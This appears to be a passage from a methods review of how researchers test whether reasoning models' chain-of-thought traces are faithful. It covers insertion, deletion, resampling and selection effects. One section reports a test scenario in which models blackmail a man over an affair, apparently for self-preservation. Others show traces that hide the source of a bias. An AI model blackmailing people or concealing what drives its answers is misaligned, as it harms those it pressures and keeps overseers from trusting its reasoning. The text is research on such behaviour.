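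Across 12 open models, 49.7 percent of cases failed. The pass rate ranged from 26 percent for Magistral-Small to 73 percent for Qwen3-32B, and from 24 percent on programming problems to 70 percent on legal questions. The main cause of failure was inconsistency after the insertion. Many of these failures were silent corrections, in which the model gave a different answer from the one the inserted argument pointed to and did not explain the change.

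Oddly, the causal condition gives a model that reads its trace carefully enough to reject a bad argument the same score as one that ignores the trace. Suppose a model first answers B and then receives a flawed argument for C. It writes that the argument misreads a table, works through the table again, and answers B. The output is consistent because the model identified the flaw. But the stance of its new reasoning and its answer are both still B, so κ is 0 and the case counts as unfaithful.

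Han and colleagues also found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the share that passed from 60 to 46 percent for MiMo-7B and from 61 to 51 percent for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that rewards for correct answers do not encourage a coherent trace. Such training also teaches models to recover from errors, so more frequent recovery could explain some of the decline.

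### Removing, isolating and shuffling steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time, by presenting each sentence alone, and by shuffling the sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer (a different measure from Liu's score of the same name). Sufficiency is the share that reproduce the answer alone. The combined score is

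$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning decorative and o4-mini's genuine, but the figures don't establish either label. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

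The low necessity scores are ambiguous because the question stays in the prompt. GPT-5.4 can reread the film review and classify it without any of the remaining sentences of the reasoning trace. The test shows that the model can answer without a given sentence, but not whether it used that sentence the first time.

The high scores have a more serious problem. Each film review can only be labelled positive or negative, so tossing a coin would reproduce o4-mini's original label about half the time. Given the review and one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini reproduced that label only 1.6 percent of the time. It is much more likely that the program often got no readable answer and counted this as a change than that o4-mini chose the opposite label in nearly every case. The program also recorded a change in 91 percent of o4-mini's labels when the sentences were shuffled.

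A control run with every sentence in its original place would expose such a fault, but Basu and Chakraborty don't describe one. They report that correcting the program that reads the answers lowered one necessity figure for Claude Opus from 73 to 3.5 percent. The comparison by Han and colleagues is better evidence about training, at least for their own measure, because the models it compares share a base model and differ only in later training.

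Basu and Chakraborty also argue that redundant reasoning can't explain the low scores. They reason that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, necessity should be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1 percent would imply 1,000 routes. But two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero if each suffices on its own, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact and the answer never changes.

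### Selection effects and placebo edits

Many researchers score only the cases in which the model's original answer was correct. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this to separate poor reasoning from failure at the task, and describes it as standard practice going back to Lanham and colleagues. Pan and Pan's *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examined 18 papers and found that their selection rules varied. It reports that Lanham and colleagues used all the traces they collected.

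An invented example shows why the choice matters. A model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Within each group, it is equally likely to answer correctly whether or not it depends on its trace.

| Questions | Total | Answer depends on the trace | Correct | Correct and dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 120 | 84 |

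The answer depends on the trace in 120 of 200 cases (60 percent). Among correct answers, it depends on the trace in 84 of 120 (70 percent), because most correct answers come from easy questions.

Counting only correct answers can also understate how often a model depends on its trace. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly from memory, ignoring its trace, but depends on its trace for 100 others and gets half of those right. It depends on its trace in 50 percent of all cases but in only 50 of the 150 correct ones, or 33 percent.

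Pan and Pan derive the general formula. Let A be 1 if the answer responds properly to the edit and C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The score for correct answers exceeds the score for all answers by

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

This is an identity, so it holds regardless of what causes the correlation. In the first invented example, it gives 0.06/0.6, or 10 percentage points.

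Researchers changed one intermediate value in arithmetic problems with several linked calculations, had a program compute the new correct answer, and checked whether the model gave it. GLM-5.3 gave the new answer in 507 of 1,000 cases (50.7 percent), and in 299 of the 515 cases it had originally answered correctly (58.1 percent). The gap between these rates is 7.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the intervals for the two smaller gaps include zero. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43 percent of the gap.

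Pan and Pan changed the value in the problem, not in the model's own trace, and the model wrote a new trace for the altered problem. Their score therefore partly measures arithmetic skill a second time, because we expect a model that solves one problem to do well on a close variant. The formula also applies to trace edits, but the 7.4-point figure may not hold for them.

Their design also includes a placebo edit, which changes the text but not its meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. Placebos matter most when researchers count any change of answer as an effect. If reversing a claim changes the answer in 30 percent of runs and harmless rewording changes it in 25 percent, only about 5 points come from the change in meaning. Pan and Pan use the placebo to check their set of problems but give no placebo results for individual models. Their main score is less affected by such instability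 because it requires the model to give one particular new answer.

Some selection remains even when every case is scored. RFEval leaves out cases in which the inserted argument supports the answer the model had already reached. It covers 73 percent of cases overall, but only 47 percent of those that ask whether a scientific paper should be accepted. The exclusion is sensible because an argument for the same answer can't test whether the argument influences the model, but it means that comparisons between fields use differently selected cases.

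### Resampling a sentence

Researchers can have the model generate alternative sentences instead of writing edits themselves. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut a trace just before a sentence and have the model continue 100 times, which usually produces a different sentence there. They also have it continue 100 times from just after the original sentence. If the sentence affects the answer, the two sets of answers should differ.

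They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(a) is the share of runs that give answer a without the sentence and Q(a) the share with it, then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 when the sentence is present and 0.6 and 0.4 when it is absent. The importance of the sentence is

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.243 + 0.555 \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

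A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Reversing the two distributions gives 0.23, so their order matters. The score also doesn't show whether the sentence made the correct answer more or less likely.

Resampling can find influences that forcing an immediate answer misses. In one example, a small DeepSeek model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading digit needs only three. Sentence 13 of its reasoning switches to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually leads to the right answer of 19. Resampling shows a jump in expected accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an answer there misses the jump because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

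The two methods also rank kinds of sentences differently. When Bogdan and colleagues forced immediate answers, calculations appeared most important. When they resampled instead, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. This makes sense because once the model has chosen a method, it will usually carry out the same calculation even if a researcher deletes one sentence of it.

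The evidence comes mainly from 20 traces on ten mathematics problems, chosen because the model solved them between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Effects are easier to detect on such problems, but the results may overstate how much single sentences matter in general. The method also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one trace with 100 new continuations each would take about 14,400 runs.

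### A similarity cutoff inside the intervention

When a model resamples a sentence, it often writes nearly the same one again. Such runs provide little information about what happens without the original sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only runs in which the new sentence differs from the old one. They count two sentences as different if the cosine similarity between their embeddings is below the median for their dataset, about 0.8.

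The experiment therefore uses a text-similarity metric again. A median cutoff also classes half of the pairs as similar, regardless of how many actually mean the same thing.

Negation could cause errors here, since many encoders give a sentence and its negation a cosine similarity well above 0.8. Suppose the original sentence is "The source is reliable", and 90 percent of runs that contain it end with the answer 1930. The table gives invented examples of what the model writes when it resamples the sentence.

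| New sentence | Share of runs | Runs ending in 1930 | Cosine with the original | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The source is not reliable" | 40% | 10% | above 0.8 | no |
| A remark about something else | 60% | 85% | below 0.8 | yes |

Of the runs that the filter keeps, 85 percent end in 1930, so the sentence's importance is only 0.01. If we include the runs with negated sentences, which the filter discards, the share falls to 55 percent and the importance rises to 0.41, so the filter makes the sentence seem much less important than it is.

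Paraphrases cause the opposite error. "This document can be trusted" may fall below the cutoff and count as different, although it leads to the same answers as the original sentence. Suppose that half of the kept runs contain such paraphrases, and that 90 percent of these runs end in 1930, compared with 60 percent of the other half. The importance is then 0.09 instead of 0.31. As long as the paraphrases lead to the same answers as the original, this error can only lower the score, because mixing Q into P brings P closer to Q.

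Whether the actual scores contain such errors depends on the encoder and on how often models write negated alternatives. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) uses the same kind of filter with a version of Sentence-BERT whose name indicates training on natural language inference data. Such data includes contradictory pairs, so this encoder may separate negations better than most. Researchers could test this by having readers or a validated judge label a sample of the resampled sentences as the same as, opposite to or unrelated to the originals. They could also report importance at several cutoffs and without the filter, because a score that hardly changes can't depend much on the encoder.

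LIFT also uses embeddings, but only to choose a replacement. If its encoder gives an inaccurate similarity for a pair, the replacement may be poor, but the program still includes the resulting answer in the score. *Thought Anchors* uses its encoder to determine which answers count.

### Content that comes back

A sentence can matter and still have a low importance score if the model writes its content again after the sentence is removed. The model still has the question and the earlier sentences, which may lead it to the same idea. If a researcher removes sentence 13, where the model decides to convert to decimal, the model may make the same decision in sentence 20. The final answers then look the same with and without sentence 13.

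Macar and colleagues address this by resampling again from any point where a similar sentence reappears. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep its content out. They compute its importance using only runs in which no similar sentence occurs anywhere in the rest of the trace.

They applied the method to a test scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Each of four models produced 20 traces that led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one that puts the model's own survival above ethics, disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Their complete removal changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. The simpler score, which ignores reappearing content, was fairly uniform across all kinds of sentence, so it would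 not have shown this difference.

A reader or judge who saw only the traces would probably have concluded that self-preservation motivated the blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about self-preservation are closer to after-the-fact rationalizations. The result applies only to these sentences, since a tendency towards self-preservation could still affect the model's choices without appearing in the text.

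The stricter score depends even more on the similarity cutoff. A single false match anywhere in the rest of the trace disqualifies a run. If 1 percent of unrelated sentences exceed the cutoff by chance, independently of one another, a run with 100 further sentences has a 37 percent chance of passing. The selection may therefore favour short traces. The metric could also count a sentence that rejects blackmail as a return of the sentence that proposed it.

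### Text that the model would not have written

A handwritten edit may be unlike anything the model would write at that point. Macar and colleagues compared handwritten edits with sentences resampled from the model itself that expressed the same themes, such as doubt or ethical concern. They also inserted sentences from other models and from the same model in other contexts. The table shows how often an insertion had no visible effect on the surrounding text.

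| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect, blackmail | No effect, whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Resampled in context | 11.4% | 7.1% |

The two kinds of edit differed more in their effect on the outcome. Inserting sentences from outside the context changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while resampled sentences reduced them by up to 100 percent. A weak effect from an outside sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores its trace. The same concern applies to RFEval, whose arguments all come from o3, and to a lesser extent to LIFT, where the model rewrites each fact in its own style.

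Resampling can test only alternatives that the model sometimes writes. If a model never expresses doubt about a source in 100 runs, resampling can't show what it would do after expressing doubt. Editing the trace to add doubt can show this, though the result may reflect the strangeness of the added text as well as its meaning.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model could still reach the correct answer after an important step was altered, because other steps contained enough information. Deleting a step generally changed the model's internal activations at later steps more than paraphrasing it did. An intervention can therefore affect the model's internal activations without changing its answer.

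Ballon and colleagues tested how well models repair flawed reasoning by giving them partial traces from weaker models that had led to wrong answers. On the difficult science questions, with a fifth of the weaker model's trace, the stronger models were right 21–34 percent of the time if they had to answer immediately and 43–68 percent if they could continue reasoning. With four fifths of the trace, the ranges fell to 16–25 and 26–50 percent. The same flawed text can therefore seem influential when a model must answer immediately and harmless when it can keep reasoning.

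### Dependence without a complete account

Even when an answer clearly depends on a trace, the trace may not contain everything that shaped the answer. Macar and colleagues demonstrated this using 40 questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made a small DeepSeek model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked one trace in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the trace's opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the trace 100 times.

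The more of the trace the researchers copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The text alone was enough to pass on the bias, so the model's answer depended on its trace, though the trace left out where the bias came from. The word "Wait", which often marks a reconsideration, occurred 30 percent less often when the hint was present. The researchers selected these traces by hand, so the experiment shows that a trace can pass on a bias without revealing its source, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

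A similar transplant would test flip pairs more directly than any similarity score. Researchers could take the reasoning from each trace, without its conclusion, and insert it into the prompt that produced the other one. If the answer changes to match the transplanted reasoning, the text contains what determined the answer, even if the two traces have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the answer doesn't change, either what determined it bypassed the reasoning or the model overrode the transplanted text. As a control, researchers could transplant reasoning from another trace that ended in the same answer as the prompt's own. That reasoning is equally foreign to the prompt but should leave the answer unchanged.
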